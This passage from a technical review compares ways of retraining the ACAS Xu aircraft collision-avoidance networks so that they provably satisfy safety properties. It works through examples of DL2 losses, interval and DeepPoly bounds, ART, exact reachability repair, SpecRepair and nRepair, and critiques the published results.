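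The gradient of the DL2 loss can also shrink near the boundary. If training reduces all four gaps to a tenth of their size, the shortfall drops to 0.01 but its gradient stays at 1. The DL2 loss drops by a factor of 10,000 and its gradient by a factor of 1,000, to 0.00005 for COC. The gradient shrinks this way only when several scores bunch together. If only the gap between strong left and COC closes, the gradient for strong left stays at 0.024.

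In every row, the push on COC is as large as the pushes on all the turns combined, so the φ2 loss works largely by lowering the COC score. That is harmless in the φ2 box, where the intruder is far away. But the same weights also determine the scores for dangerous encounters, where a lower COC score could make the network advise COC when a turn is needed. The prediction loss has to prevent this, with some help from the losses for φ3 and φ4, which push the COC score up.

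A smooth minimum can reach all the scores without fading. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, replace the minimum in "or" with

−(1/p) · log(Σ e^(−p · gap))

where a larger p brings the result closer to the true minimum. With p = 5, the gradient for COC in the example is 1, and the four turns share an equal and opposite push: 46% goes to strong left, 28% to weak left, 17% to weak right and 10% to strong right. The drawback is that the loss itself comes out at about −0.06, although φ2 fails. Zero no longer marks the boundary between satisfied and violated.

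The choice also matters for properties built with "and", such as φ10, which requires COC to be lowest, so all four comparisons must hold. In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) compare logics by a criterion called shadow-lifting, which says that improving any one part of an "and" should improve the whole. DL2's sum meets this criterion, but a maximum doesn't, because it depends only on the worst comparison. This is a disadvantage for "and", but less of one for "or", where fixing a single comparison is enough.

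### Searching with the same functions

The DL2 loss and the distance are both zero at an input where φ2 holds, and usually at nearby inputs too, so a gradient search that starts there has no gradient to follow.

Fischer and colleagues avoid this by minimising the loss of the opposite property. For φ2, the opposite property is the same "and" as in the verifier's query, and its DL2 loss is the sum of the amounts by which other scores exceed the COC score. The loss falls as the COC score gets closer to being the highest, but it reaches zero at the first counterexample, so the search stops there even if a much worse one is nearby.

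The satisfaction function keeps falling as the violation grows. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues minimise it with a global optimiser that needs only the function's values. They continue to the minimum instead of stopping at the first negative value because they found that this led to more successful repairs.

### φ1 and the units of the scores

φ1 requires the COC score to be at most 1,500. This is one comparison with a fixed number, so all three translations give the same loss:

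max(y_COC − 1,500, 0)

If the bound on the COC score is 1,500, a score of 1,520 has a loss of 20. But networks usually work with normalised numbers, so the bound has to be normalised too. Training typically subtracts an average from each input and output and divides by a range. For example, if the network's outputs equal (raw score − 10)/400, the bound becomes 3.725, a score of 1,520 becomes 3.775, and the loss is 0.05.

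The loss and the verification query must both use this conversion. If the loss compares normalised scores with 1,500, it is zero almost everywhere and has no effect on training. If it compares raw scores with 3.725, it penalises nearly every ordinary COC score and drives the network towards advising COC throughout the box. A query that compares normalised scores with 1,500 would allow raw scores of up to 600,010, so the verifier could report that φ1 holds for a network that violates it.

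The input limits need the same care. An unconverted distance of 55,947.691 feet lies far outside the range a normalised network can handle sensibly. An upper limit can also be entered as a lower one by mistake. Flinkow and colleagues correctly state in their written-out example of φ2 that the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, but then list 60 as the lower limit of the box. A loss built on that box would train the network on fast intruders instead of nearly stationary ones.

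φ2 compares the scores only with each other, so it holds or fails in the same places whatever the units, provided that all five outputs share one conversion. The size of its loss still changes. Dividing the scores by 400 divides the shortfall by 400 and the DL2 product by 400⁴, or about 26 billion.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, point out that DL2 bases its penalty on the absolute difference between the two numbers. It penalises 21 ≤ 20 by 1 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 by 1,000, although both exceed the bound by 5%. For the fuzzy logics in their comparison, they divide this difference by the combined size of the two numbers, which gives about 0.024 in both cases.

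### Choosing the weight

The weight λ has to compensate for all these differences in scale. At the example scores, the shortfall's gradient is about 25 times as large as DL2's, so a weight that suits one loss is much too large or too small for the other. For DL2, the right weight also changes during training as the gaps shrink.

Finding a good weight for the property loss by trial and error takes many training runs. Flinkow and colleagues' 2023 comparison trained image classifiers with 15 weights between 0 and 10 for each logic. The best weights for DL2 on three datasets were 0.4, 0.6 and 7. Results did not rise or fall steadily with the weight, and results from short training runs did not reliably predict those from long ones. A badly chosen weight could make a weaker logic look better than a stronger one, so researchers who try only a few weights may learn little about the logic itself.

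Lin and colleagues skip the search and add the two losses with equal weight. Another option is to set λ in proportion to the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, as Flinkow and colleagues do in their 2026 paper:

λ ∝ ‖∇L_pred‖ / ‖∇L_prop‖

This offsets the fading of the DL2 product, since the weight grows as the gradient of the property loss shrinks. However, the weight doesn't depend on whether the property holds. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues instead give each counterexample its own weight, which starts at 1 and doubles whenever the network still fails on that counterexample after a round of training. A counterexample on which the network keeps failing can eventually outweigh the prediction loss.

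### When the labels break the property

The original training data is unpublished, so researchers run the original network on sampled inputs and use its scores as oracle labels. Where the original network violates a property, these labels violate it too, so reducing the loss on the labels can increase the property loss.

How serious this conflict is depends on what the labels contain. If they give only the best advisory, φ2 does not conflict with them. In the example, the label is strong right, and the network can satisfy φ2 by lowering the COC score below the strong left score while still advising strong right.

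If the labels give all five scores, the conflict is unavoidable. If the prediction loss is the sum of squared errors, the network comes closest to the labels without scoring COC above strong left when it scores both at 0.45, which gives a prediction loss of 0.005. Whether training reaches this point depends on λ, the weight on the property loss. With the shortfall as the property loss, any λ of at least 0.1 closes the gap between the two scores at this input, while a λ of 0.04 leaves a gap of 0.06. DL2 needs a λ of about 7.6 because its gradient for strong left is only about 0.013 when the two scores are equal.

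φ7 and φ8 create a conflict even when the labels give only the advisory. The networks that break them advise a forbidden turn, so no retrained network can match every label and satisfy the property. Researchers have to drop those labels, correct them or accept the disagreement.

The same problem affects testing. Lin and colleagues note that test sets labelled by unsafe networks "may contain unsafe points". They therefore used nine networks already reported as safe to measure how much their method reduces accuracy. Those networks had no violations to remove, so the result may understate how much accuracy an unsafe network would lose when repaired.

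Conflicting labels are rare in practice because few training inputs fall inside the property boxes. Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training inputs uniformly from the whole input range, and the boxes are so small that only about two of these inputs would fall in the φ2 box and almost certainly none in the φ3 box. The prediction loss therefore has little direct influence inside the boxes, and the scores there depend almost entirely on the property loss. Adding labelled inputs from the boxes would protect the advisories, but it would also bring back conflicting labels.

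### Why zero loss at every sample is not a proof

A positive point loss reveals a counterexample, but a loss of zero establishes only that the property holds at that input. A small network shows how much this can miss:

y = 1,000 · [ReLU(x − 0.502) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.508)]

Suppose y is zero for x between 0 and 1, except for a narrow spike between 0.502 and 0.508, where it rises to 3. The property that y is at most 1 fails at x = 0.505, but if we test it at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the loss is zero at all 101 points. A gradient search from any of these points also misses the violation, because the function is flat there.

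The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so dense sampling takes a lot of computation. A grid with ten values for each input has 100,000 points, and in the φ2 box neighbouring values of each angle are still 40 degrees apart.

Flinkow and colleagues measured how much the results of testing and proof can differ. They used DL2 to train classifiers on small pictures of clothing and footwear. The property required that, under slight changes to the pixels, a clothing item's true class score above every footwear class, and a footwear item's true class above every clothing class. A gradient attack failed to find a violation for 99.8% of the test pictures. Marabou, checking a random subset, proved the property for only 31.0% and ran out of time on 36.6%. It found counterexamples for the remaining third or so, nearly all of which the attack must have missed. These pictures have hundreds of inputs and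 an ACAS Xu network has only five, so an attack searching an ACAS Xu box should miss less, but the result shows that surviving an attack can be weak evidence that a property holds.

Training on a point loss also tends to stop too early. Once the loss is zero at every tested input, its gradient is zero too, even if COC is almost tied with another score. The query for φ2 counts an exact tie as a violation, but the distance and the shortfall are both zero there.

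A margin m helps with near-ties. Replacing each gap with max(y_COC − y_a + m, 0) keeps the loss positive until COC is at least m below some other score. Fischer and colleagues include a similar margin in one of their image constraints. The margin allows for rounding and small changes in the scores between samples, but a large enough change can still violate the property. Zero loss proves the property only if the loss is a region loss, which uses bounds on the outputs for every input in the box.

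## Training on output bounds for whole input regions

ART, Lin and colleagues' training method, bounds the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs. Its region loss is the largest distance from any output within those bounds to the safe set. Training then reduces this loss to zero.

### A worked example with intervals

Lin and colleagues explain the method on a tiny network for a car's radar. Its inputs are the speed v at which an object approaches and the object's direction θ. Its outputs are a score y₁ for reporting the object and a score y₂ for ignoring it. Here, unlike in ACAS Xu, the highest score wins. The network computes

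p₁ = v + 0.5θ, p₂ = v − θ

q₁ = ReLU(p₁), q₂ = ReLU(p₂)

y₁ = q₁ − q₂, y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The car must not ignore an object in front of it that is stationary or approaching, so the property requires y₁ > y₂ whenever v is between 0 and 5 and θ is between 0.5 and 2.5. These weights violate the property because, for v = 4 and θ = 1, the scores are 1.5 for reporting and 5.25 for ignoring.

Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs for the whole box. It works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity from the limits on the quantities before it:

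| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 5 |
| θ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| p₁ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| p₂ | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| q₁ | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| q₂ | 0 | 4.5 |
| y₁ | −4.25 | 6.25 |
| y₂ | 0.125 | 7.625 |

The worst case within these bounds combines the highest y₂ with the lowest y₁, a difference of 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The loss is the distance from this worst case to the safe set, which is 11.875/√2, or about 8.4.

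No real input produces a difference that large, because the lower bound on y₁ uses q₁ = 0.25 while the upper bound on y₂ uses q₁ = 6.25. The largest difference the network can produce is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5, so the other 5.5 comes from the looseness of the bounds. During training, part of the gradient therefore changes the weights to correct an error that doesn't exist.

Smaller boxes have tighter bounds. Halving the range of each input gives four pieces:

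| v | θ | Bound on y₂ − y₁ | Largest real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |

The bounds are now too high by 2.75 in every piece, half as much as before. But all four pieces contain real violations, so splitting alone cannot bring the loss to zero with these weights. ART therefore alternates between changing the weights and splitting the pieces with the largest loss. In this example, the loss reached zero after 11 iterations, with the box split into 76 pieces.

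### Why zero loss is a proof

The bounds for a piece contain every output that the network can produce there, and usually some that it can't. The loss is the largest distance to the safe set among all of them. Since a distance is never negative, a largest distance of zero means that every distance is zero, so every real output is in the safe set. The pieces together cover the box, so the property holds throughout the box once the loss is zero for every piece. (The distance is also zero for an exact tie, so in this example the proof is strictly of y₁ ≥ y₂.)

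The converse is false, because a network can satisfy the property and still have a positive loss when the bounds are loose. If the bounds on a piece are too high by 2.75, the loss stays positive until y₁ exceeds y₂ by at least 2.75 everywhere in that piece. Loose bounds act like a margin, which protects against near-ties but also forces larger changes to the network than the property requires. Training can also lower the loss by making the network easier to bound, for example by shrinking weights that make the intervals wide. This can also change advisories that were already correct.

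### DeepPoly bounds as a loss

For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used DeepPoly bounds, which are linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the radar example, p₁ is always positive, so q₁ = p₁. The value of p₂ can have either sign, and DeepPoly bounds its ReLU from above by a straight line between the two ends of its range:

q₂ ≤ (4.5/7) · (p₂ + 2.5)

Substituting both into y₂ − y₁ = 2q₂ − 0.5q₁ gives

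y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0.786v − 1.536θ + 3.214

The right side is largest at the highest v and the lowest θ, where it equals 6.375. This is the true maximum, so DeepPoly's bound is exact without splitting, while intervals overestimated the maximum by 5.5. The bound is exact because only one ReLU was uncertain. In an ACAS Xu network, many ReLUs can be uncertain, and loose bounds in one layer make the bounds in the next even looser, so splitting is still useful.

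The coefficients of the linear bound are computed from the network's weights by ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation can compute how the bound changes with each weight, and the bound can be used as a loss. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it to make image classifiers robust to small changes in their inputs. For each wrong class, the method bounds how far its score can exceed the correct class's score, then adds up the positive bounds. When comparisons are joined by "and", ART takes the maximum instead, so only the worst comparison contributes to the gradient.

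Chi and colleagues also leave the original weights unchanged. They train a small extra network, a patch, for each region and add its output to the original network's output when the input lies in that region. On ACAS Xu, a patch that was active only inside a property's box would preserve every advisory outside it, but the scores could jump at the edge of the box. In their own application, Chi and colleagues also apply patches to inputs outside the repaired regions, hoping to make the network more robust there too.

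### Retraining all 45 networks

Lin and colleagues counted 36 of the 45 networks as unsafe and nine as safe. For each network, they used 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs with oracle labels. They started training from the original weights where these were available.

The prediction loss was cross-entropy on the best advisory, which avoids a conflict with φ2 but doesn't train the new scores to match the original costs. A retrained network could therefore give the right advisories with scores that ACAS Xu can't sensibly average, and Lin and colleagues measured only the advisories.

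The training loop ran as follows:

1. Before the weights change, ART splits the property boxes into as many as 5,000 pieces.
2. In each epoch, it computes DeepPoly bounds for every piece and adds up the distances to the safe set.
3. It adds the cross-entropy loss and updates the network.
4. It halves up to 200 of the pieces with the largest loss.
5. It stops when the property loss is zero and the prediction loss is low enough, or after 100 epochs.

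ART halves a piece along one of the five inputs. For each input, it multiplies the width of the range by the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, and it picks the input with the largest product. In the φ2 box, the two angles cover the full circle, while the other three inputs cover less than a tenth of their general ranges, so most early cuts probably divide the angles. If every cut did, 5,000 pieces would each span about 5 degrees in both angles.

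The table below gives the results. Agreement is the share of the 5,000 test inputs on which the retrained network gives the same advisory as the original.

| Networks | Splitting | Certified | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
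| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

With splitting, ART certified every network. The percentages imply that without splitting, it failed to certify two of the unsafe networks and one of the safe ones. Splitting also raised mean agreement by just under two points and lengthened training only from 58 to 69 seconds per network.

So the region loss accounted for most of the improvement, even without splitting. This is surprising for φ2, because a single set of DeepPoly bounds over such a large box is normally very loose. Training must have made the networks much easier to bound tightly.

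Splitting mattered more in a second experiment, on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The original network satisfied 328 of 500 properties and was 99.87% accurate. ART certified 481 properties at 96.83% accuracy with splitting, and 420 at 86.3% accuracy without it. A loss of zero proves that the network satisfies the properties, but gradient descent may not reach it. Even with splitting, training settled in a local minimum where the loss was still above zero.

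Although the nine safe networks supposedly needed no repair, ART reduced their mean agreement from 100% to 96.25%, almost the same as for the unsafe networks. Correcting wrong outputs therefore does not explain most of the loss, which could come from satisfying loose bounds or from relearning the advisories from only 10,000 examples.

### The same distance as a point loss

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the bounds were necessary. They retrained eight networks that together cover all ten properties, using the same distance to the safe set as the loss but computing it at individual inputs. One version used 5,000 points sampled from the property boxes. The other used counterexamples from ReluVal, a verifier that bounds outputs with symbolic intervals. Both versions also used the original training set to preserve the advisories.

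Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and agreement sometimes fell sharply. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample version after 20 epochs because it was no longer improving. They concluded that it is harder to produce safe networks by retraining on counterexamples than by training on bounds.

The version with sampled points supports this fairly well. It used 5,000 points where ART starts with up to 5,000 pieces, so the two losses had roughly the same number of terms, but only the pieces cover the boxes completely. If a network has four properties and the points are split equally among them, each box gets 1,250 points, about as dense as a grid with four values per input.

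The evidence against counterexamples is weaker, because the comparison changed several things at once:

- **Fresh counterexamples.** Retraining can remove the known violations and create others nearby. A verifier can find these if it runs again after the weights change, but Lin and colleagues describe only collecting counterexamples, not collecting new ones as training went on.
- **Margin.** Loose bounds gave ART a margin. The point losses had none, although adding one is easy.
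- **Amount of data.** Lin and colleagues do not give the number of counterexamples. If it was small, those few inputs had to represent entire boxes.
- **The test of success.** The paper plots a "correctness rate" for the point-loss networks but does not name the verifier behind it. If the test used DeepPoly bounds, it favoured ART, which trains networks to pass exactly that test. A complete verifier might have proved properties that DeepPoly left undecided.

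Networks trained on points can be harder to verify than networks trained on whole regions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the verifier α,β-CROWN for control systems, describes a training method close to ART's. The method averages how far the verifier's bounds violate the property over many pieces of the input region, and splits the pieces that remain unproved. In a simulated quadrotor drone task, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial also recommends adding counterexamples to the region loss as an extra safeguard.

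In the control experiment, one simple form of point training failed on eight networks. This doesn't establish that training on bounds is necessary, since a point-training loop with fresh counterexamples, a margin and a complete verifier might do much better.

### Exact unsafe regions instead of bounds

If loose bounds cause unnecessary changes, computing the outputs exactly should preserve more of the advisories. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on the same networks in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*.

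The method cuts the property's input box into pieces on which the network is linear and computes the exact set of outputs for each piece. Each set is a convex shape with flat sides. The method keeps the part of each set that breaks the property and traces it back to the inputs that produce it. This finds all the violations in the box and describes them by the corners of these unsafe shapes.

The method computes its loss at the corners. For each corner, it finds the nearest safe output and places a target slightly beyond it, inside the safe set. The loss is the sum of the distances from the corners' outputs to their targets. After 200 epochs of training on these corners, the method recomputes the unsafe regions. It repeats this cycle up to 100 times.

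Between exact analyses, the corners stay fixed while the weights change, so the loss is a point loss on well-chosen inputs. The network is proved safe only if the next exact analysis finds no unsafe region.

Yang and colleagues write that the corners include the output farthest from the safe set. This may not be true for φ2, because it is an "or" of comparisons. Suppose COC scores 0.4 above weak left and ties with strong left at one corner, while at another it ties with weak left and scores 0.4 above strong left. Both corners lie on the edge of the safe set. Halfway between them, COC scores 0.2 above both advisories, which is a real violation if the other two advisories also score lower than COC. Training could miss this violation, but the exact analysis would still find it.

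Yang and colleagues tried two versions. One used only the property loss and no training data, and relied on small steps from the original weights to preserve the advisories. The other added a prediction loss on 10,000 inputs with oracle labels. They compared both with ART at its default settings:

| Method | Repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% | 99.92% |
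| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% | 99.92% |
| Exact regions, no training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% | 100% |
| Exact regions, with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% | 100% |

On 5,000 test inputs, a mean agreement of 96.23% means about 190 changed advisories per network, and 99.74% means 13. The version with training data had an advantage because Yang and colleagues tried six settings on each network and reported the best. The version without training data used one setting for every network and did almost as well, so choosing the best setting doesn't explain the gap.

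The ART figures are probably not an independent replication. With splitting, the lowest agreement matches the 90.38% that Lin and colleagues reported for their unsafe networks, and the highest matches the 99.92% for their safe ones. The second match probably arises because their nine "safe" networks were N1,1 to N1,9, to which φ2 does not apply. Yang and colleagues count N1,9, which violates φ7, as unsafe, so its result would have moved from the safe group to the unsafe one. If so, the rerun confirms that the published code reproduces the published results, but it doesn't show how much they vary between training runs.

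Yang and colleagues also found that agreement under ART fell quickly early in training, in some cases to below 20%, and then recovered. They suggest that ART first finds a safe network far from the original and then relearns the advisories from the training data. This would explain why ART reduced agreement as much for the safe networks as for the unsafe ones. It would also mean that the final agreement depends on how much of it 10,000 examples can restore, so ART might reach higher agreement with more examples, though neither paper tests this.

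For example, the original N2,1 network violated φ2 but satisfied φ3 and φ4. Both methods removed the violation. The exact method left the outputs in the φ3 and φ4 boxes almost unchanged, while ART changed them substantially. In most of the φ2 violations, COC had the highest score and strong right the second-highest. The exact method mainly raised the score for strong right, since putting it above COC's was the smallest change that satisfied the property.

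The exact method needs much more time and memory when the box is large. For 33 of the networks, it took 66 seconds on average, against 89 for ART with splitting. For the other two, N1,9 and N2,9, which have to satisfy φ7 and φ8, it took about two hours and one hour, while ART took no more than 91 seconds for either. *Veritex*, the published code for the exact method, requires 32 GB of memory to repair the 33 easier networks and a machine with 384 GB to repair all 35.

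The results favour the exact method for φ2, where it takes about as long as ART and keeps far more of the original advisories. ART's speed is an advantage for φ7 and φ8, and a practical system could use a different method for each network.

### No recheck with Marabou

Neither paper reports checking any retrained network with Marabou, which both cite only as related work. Lin and colleagues used their own implementation of DeepPoly, and Yang and colleagues used their own reachability analysis.

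An independent check would be especially useful for ART, because the same code computes the training loss and decides whether the property holds. If a bug made some bounds too tight, the final proof would contain the same error. Training could make the error worse, since gradient descent lowers the computed bound whether or not it is valid. Rounding is a smaller concern because, although ART may stop as soon as the computed bound reaches the edge of the safe set, the real outputs usually lie some way inside it.

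Marabou should be able to confirm ART's results quickly. It computes DeepPoly bounds and can split the input box, and a split is already known for which those bounds are enough to verify these networks. The networks repaired with exact regions may be harder to verify. Their training stops once the unsafe regions are gone, so some outputs may lie very close to the edge of the safe set. Marabou would then need much tighter bounds, and small rounding errors would matter more.

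The check would need little preparation because *Veritex* can save a repaired network in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and reads the properties in VNN-LIB, the verifier competition's format. Anyone who reruns the repair could pass the files to Marabou or to one of the verifiers that decided all 186 original queries.

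## Retraining on counterexamples, with and without differentiable logic

Lin and colleagues had little success with retraining on counterexamples, but they seem to have collected the counterexamples only once. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' tool, SpecRepair, searches for new ones after each round of retraining. On ACAS Xu it produced certified networks in 28 of 36 cases, while retraining with DL2 did so in only 3.

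### The SpecRepair loop

SpecRepair uses its satisfaction function, which is negative wherever the outputs break the property, for both searching and training:

1. For each property, a global optimiser searches the box for the input where the function is lowest, which is the worst violation it can find.
2. Training resumes from the current weights. The loss is the prediction loss plus a penalty for each counterexample: the size of the violation there, times a weight that starts at 1.
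3. If the network still breaks the property at a counterexample, the weight for that counterexample doubles and training continues.
4. Once the network passes at every known counterexample, the optimiser searches the box again.
5. When this search finds nothing, the verifier ERAN tries to prove the property. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the optimiser missed, SpecRepair goes back to retraining.

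A small calculation shows why the doubling matters. Suppose COC scores 10 more than the next-highest advisory at a counterexample to φ2, and the prediction loss is half the squared change in this gap g. With a penalty weight μ, training minimises

½(g − 10)² + μ · max(0, g)

When μ is below 10, the minimum is at g = 10 − μ, so weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 leave gaps of 9, 8, 6 and 2. A weight of 16 closes the gap. To choose a fixed weight, the user would have to know in advance how strongly the label loss opposes the change.

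Bauer-Marquart and colleagues chose the optimiser by running three on φ2 for all 45 networks. Differential evolution was the fastest, but they used SHGO because it found more severe violations and evaluated the network only a few times.

SpecRepair runs ERAN last because ERAN is slow. The median times were 6.5 seconds for searching, 13 for retraining and 265 for verification. SpecRepair usually has to call ERAN only once.

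### Results on 36 cases

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with DL2, nRepair and minimal modification. DL2 adds its loss to ordinary training. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced nRepair, which corrects the network separately in different parts of the box. Minimal modification, from *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020), uses Marabou to search for new weights. Each tool had three hours per case, and ERAN checked the final networks.

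| Tool | Certified | Failed | Unknown | Timeout | Median agreement | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 1996.1 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | – | 10,832 s |

Agreement is measured against the original network on uniformly sampled inputs. The score error is the average difference between the original and new scores. Both medians cover only the certified networks, so DL2's medians come from just three.

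SpecRepair's low score error is valuable because ACAS Xu averages and combines scores in flight.

Almost all the cases concern φ2:

| Property | Cases | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | 33 | 28 certified | 29 certified | 3 certified |
| φ7 on N1,9 | 1 | unknown | timeout | failed |
| φ8 on N2,9 | 1 | timeout | unknown | failed |
| φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 together on N2,9 | 1 | timeout | timeout | failed |

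For φ2, SpecRepair and nRepair both certified the same 24 of the 33 networks, and one or the other certified each of the remaining nine. No tool certified any of the other three cases, which include φ7 and φ8, the two properties whose repair should bring a network closer to the lookup table.

In the φ2 cases, the certificate likewise covers only φ2. Retraining for φ2 can also lower the COC score in head-on encounters, so a network could come to satisfy φ2 but start violating φ3 or φ4. The combined case on N2,9 tests for this. SpecRepair timed out on that case, although it certified the same network for φ2 alone. The 28 certificates are therefore weaker than those of Lin and colleagues or Yang and colleagues, whose repaired networks had to satisfy all the properties that applied to them.

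Some of the undecided cases may be due more to ERAN than to the retraining. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues kept ERAN's default settings, which include an internal time limit, and they note that a longer limit would avoid the "unknown" results. The best verifiers of 2025 decided every query about the original networks in under two minutes each. They might also decide the two unknown cases, φ2 on N3,6 and φ7 on N1,9, and in the other undecided cases they would leave more of the three hours for retraining.

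### The missing network and the 14.5% result

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report using 34 networks in one place and 35 instances in another, while the results for three of the four tools add up to 36. Their case-by-case list contains 36 cases on 34 different networks: 33 networks with φ2, N1,9 with φ7, and N2,9 two more times, with φ8 and with the combined properties. The 35 remains unexplained, though it matches the number of timeouts for minimal modification.

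The correct number of unsafe networks is 35, and the one missing from the list is N5,3, which also violates φ2. Dong and colleagues had to correct N5,3 in only two parts of the φ2 box, fewer than for any other network, so its violations may be easy to overlook.

A more serious oddity is that SpecRepair counts as successful on N2,7 even though the listed agreement is 14.5%, while every other certified network is at 98.1% or above. If the figure is right, the repaired network gives a different advisory on 85% of inputs and is useless. It is probably a mistake, because the score error for N2,7 is 0.15, similar to that of N2,8 (0.14, with 99.6% agreement) and N4,8 (0.16, with 99.1%). The appendix also lists 14.5% as SpecRepair's minimum, so any mistake entered the data before the authors compiled the tables. The 14.5% figure hardly affects the median.

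The appendix also wrongly attributes nRepair's median agreement and score error to DL2, and DL2's to minimal modification, which never produced a network. The case-by-case list supports the figures in the table above.

### Why DL2 certified only three networks

DL2 succeeded on N2,2, N2,7 and N4,3, all for φ2. SpecRepair's satisfaction function also turns a logical formula into a training loss, so these results don't show that differentiable logic fails on ACAS Xu. The comparison is between two such rules, used in tools that differ in several other ways.

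One difference is the weight on the property loss. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran DL2 with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and kept the best result, while SpecRepair doubles its weights as long as necessary. The right weight for DL2's product depends heavily on the units of the scores, so a search over five weights may miss it, though it would be reasonable for many losses. In the earlier example, DL2 needed a weight of about 7.6, which is 15 times the largest one tried here.

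The prediction losses also differ. The DL2 code has cross-entropy built in, which ignores the size of the scores. This choice of loss is separate from the logic, and it probably explains why DL2's score error is 60 times SpecRepair's. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss suited to the task, DL2 repaired no networks. That is consistent with the conflict between φ2 and oracle labels that contain all five scores, which a small fixed weight cannot overcome.

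DL2 also has no stopping rule except a large number of iterations, so it may reach a safe network and then keep training it. SpecRepair stops when its search finds no more violations, which is a good time to attempt a proof.

The same tools produced a very different pattern on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The property was that the predicted class must stay the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.03.

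| Task | Cases | Certified with SpecRepair | Certified with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 36 | 28 | 3 |
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

DL2 translated the same kind of property by the same rules for both classifiers, but its success rate was 10% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR10, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suspect the cause is DL2's search for counterexamples, because an earlier training method had already made the MNIST network resistant to attack. The weight also mattered on MNIST, where eight of the ten successes occurred with only one of the five weights, and a weight of 0.1 never worked. On CIFAR10, all five weights produced successes.

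The image results do not rule out that the fading gradient of DL2's product for "or" hurt it on ACAS Xu. Keeping the same class requires the correct score to beat every other score, which is an "and", while φ2 is an "or". Testing the gradient's effect would require putting the DL2 product into SpecRepair's loop and keeping everything else the same, including the search, prediction loss and doubling weights. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not run that experiment.

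The result shows only that training for a set number of iterations with the existing DL2 code and a fixed weight of up to 0.5 does not dependably produce a network that provably satisfies φ2. A DL2 loss with better weights and a stopping rule was not tested.

### nRepair: a corrected copy for each part of the box

nRepair leaves the original network alone and adds corrected copies of it for the parts of the property box where DeepPoly cannot prove the property. Dong and colleagues start with the whole box. If DeepPoly fails, they halve the box and try again on each half. When they can't split a part any further, they find a counterexample in it and correct a copy of the network there.

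The correction changes one unit at a time. nRepair computes how strongly each unit's output affects the loss at the counterexample and picks the unit with the largest effect. It replaces that unit's output with a constant, a small step from its current value in the direction that lowers the loss. Then DeepPoly checks the copy on that part of the box. nRepair repeats these steps until the proof succeeds or it reaches its limit, which for an ACAS Xu network is 15 units, each changed at most 50 times.

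For φ2, the loss is the COC score's share in a softmax:

exp(y_COC) / Σ exp(y_a)

With scores of 0.5 for COC and 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the turns, the share is about 0.24. It never reaches zero, even when φ2 holds by a wide margin, so it isn't a property loss in the sense used so far. This isn't a problem for nRepair, which uses DeepPoly to determine when to stop.

Each correction changes only about three units on average, but Dong and colleagues needed between 2 and 22 corrected parts per network, so the repaired system can be some 20 times the size of the original. This uses up part of the memory that compressing the table was meant to save. Verification also took 99.98% of the running time on ACAS Xu, because almost every trial change needs its own proof.

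In their own tests, Dong and colleagues repaired every faulty part for 31 of the 34 networks that violate φ2. They also repaired 9 of 11 faulty parts for φ7 on N1,9 and all 11 for φ8 on N2,9, although no tool in the later comparison managed to repair φ8 on that network. For the parts they couldn't repair, they suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls there.

Their figure for agreement with the original network is also much higher, averaging 97.5% against a median of 87.6% in the later comparison. They measured it only inside the property box, on inputs where the original network already satisfied the property.

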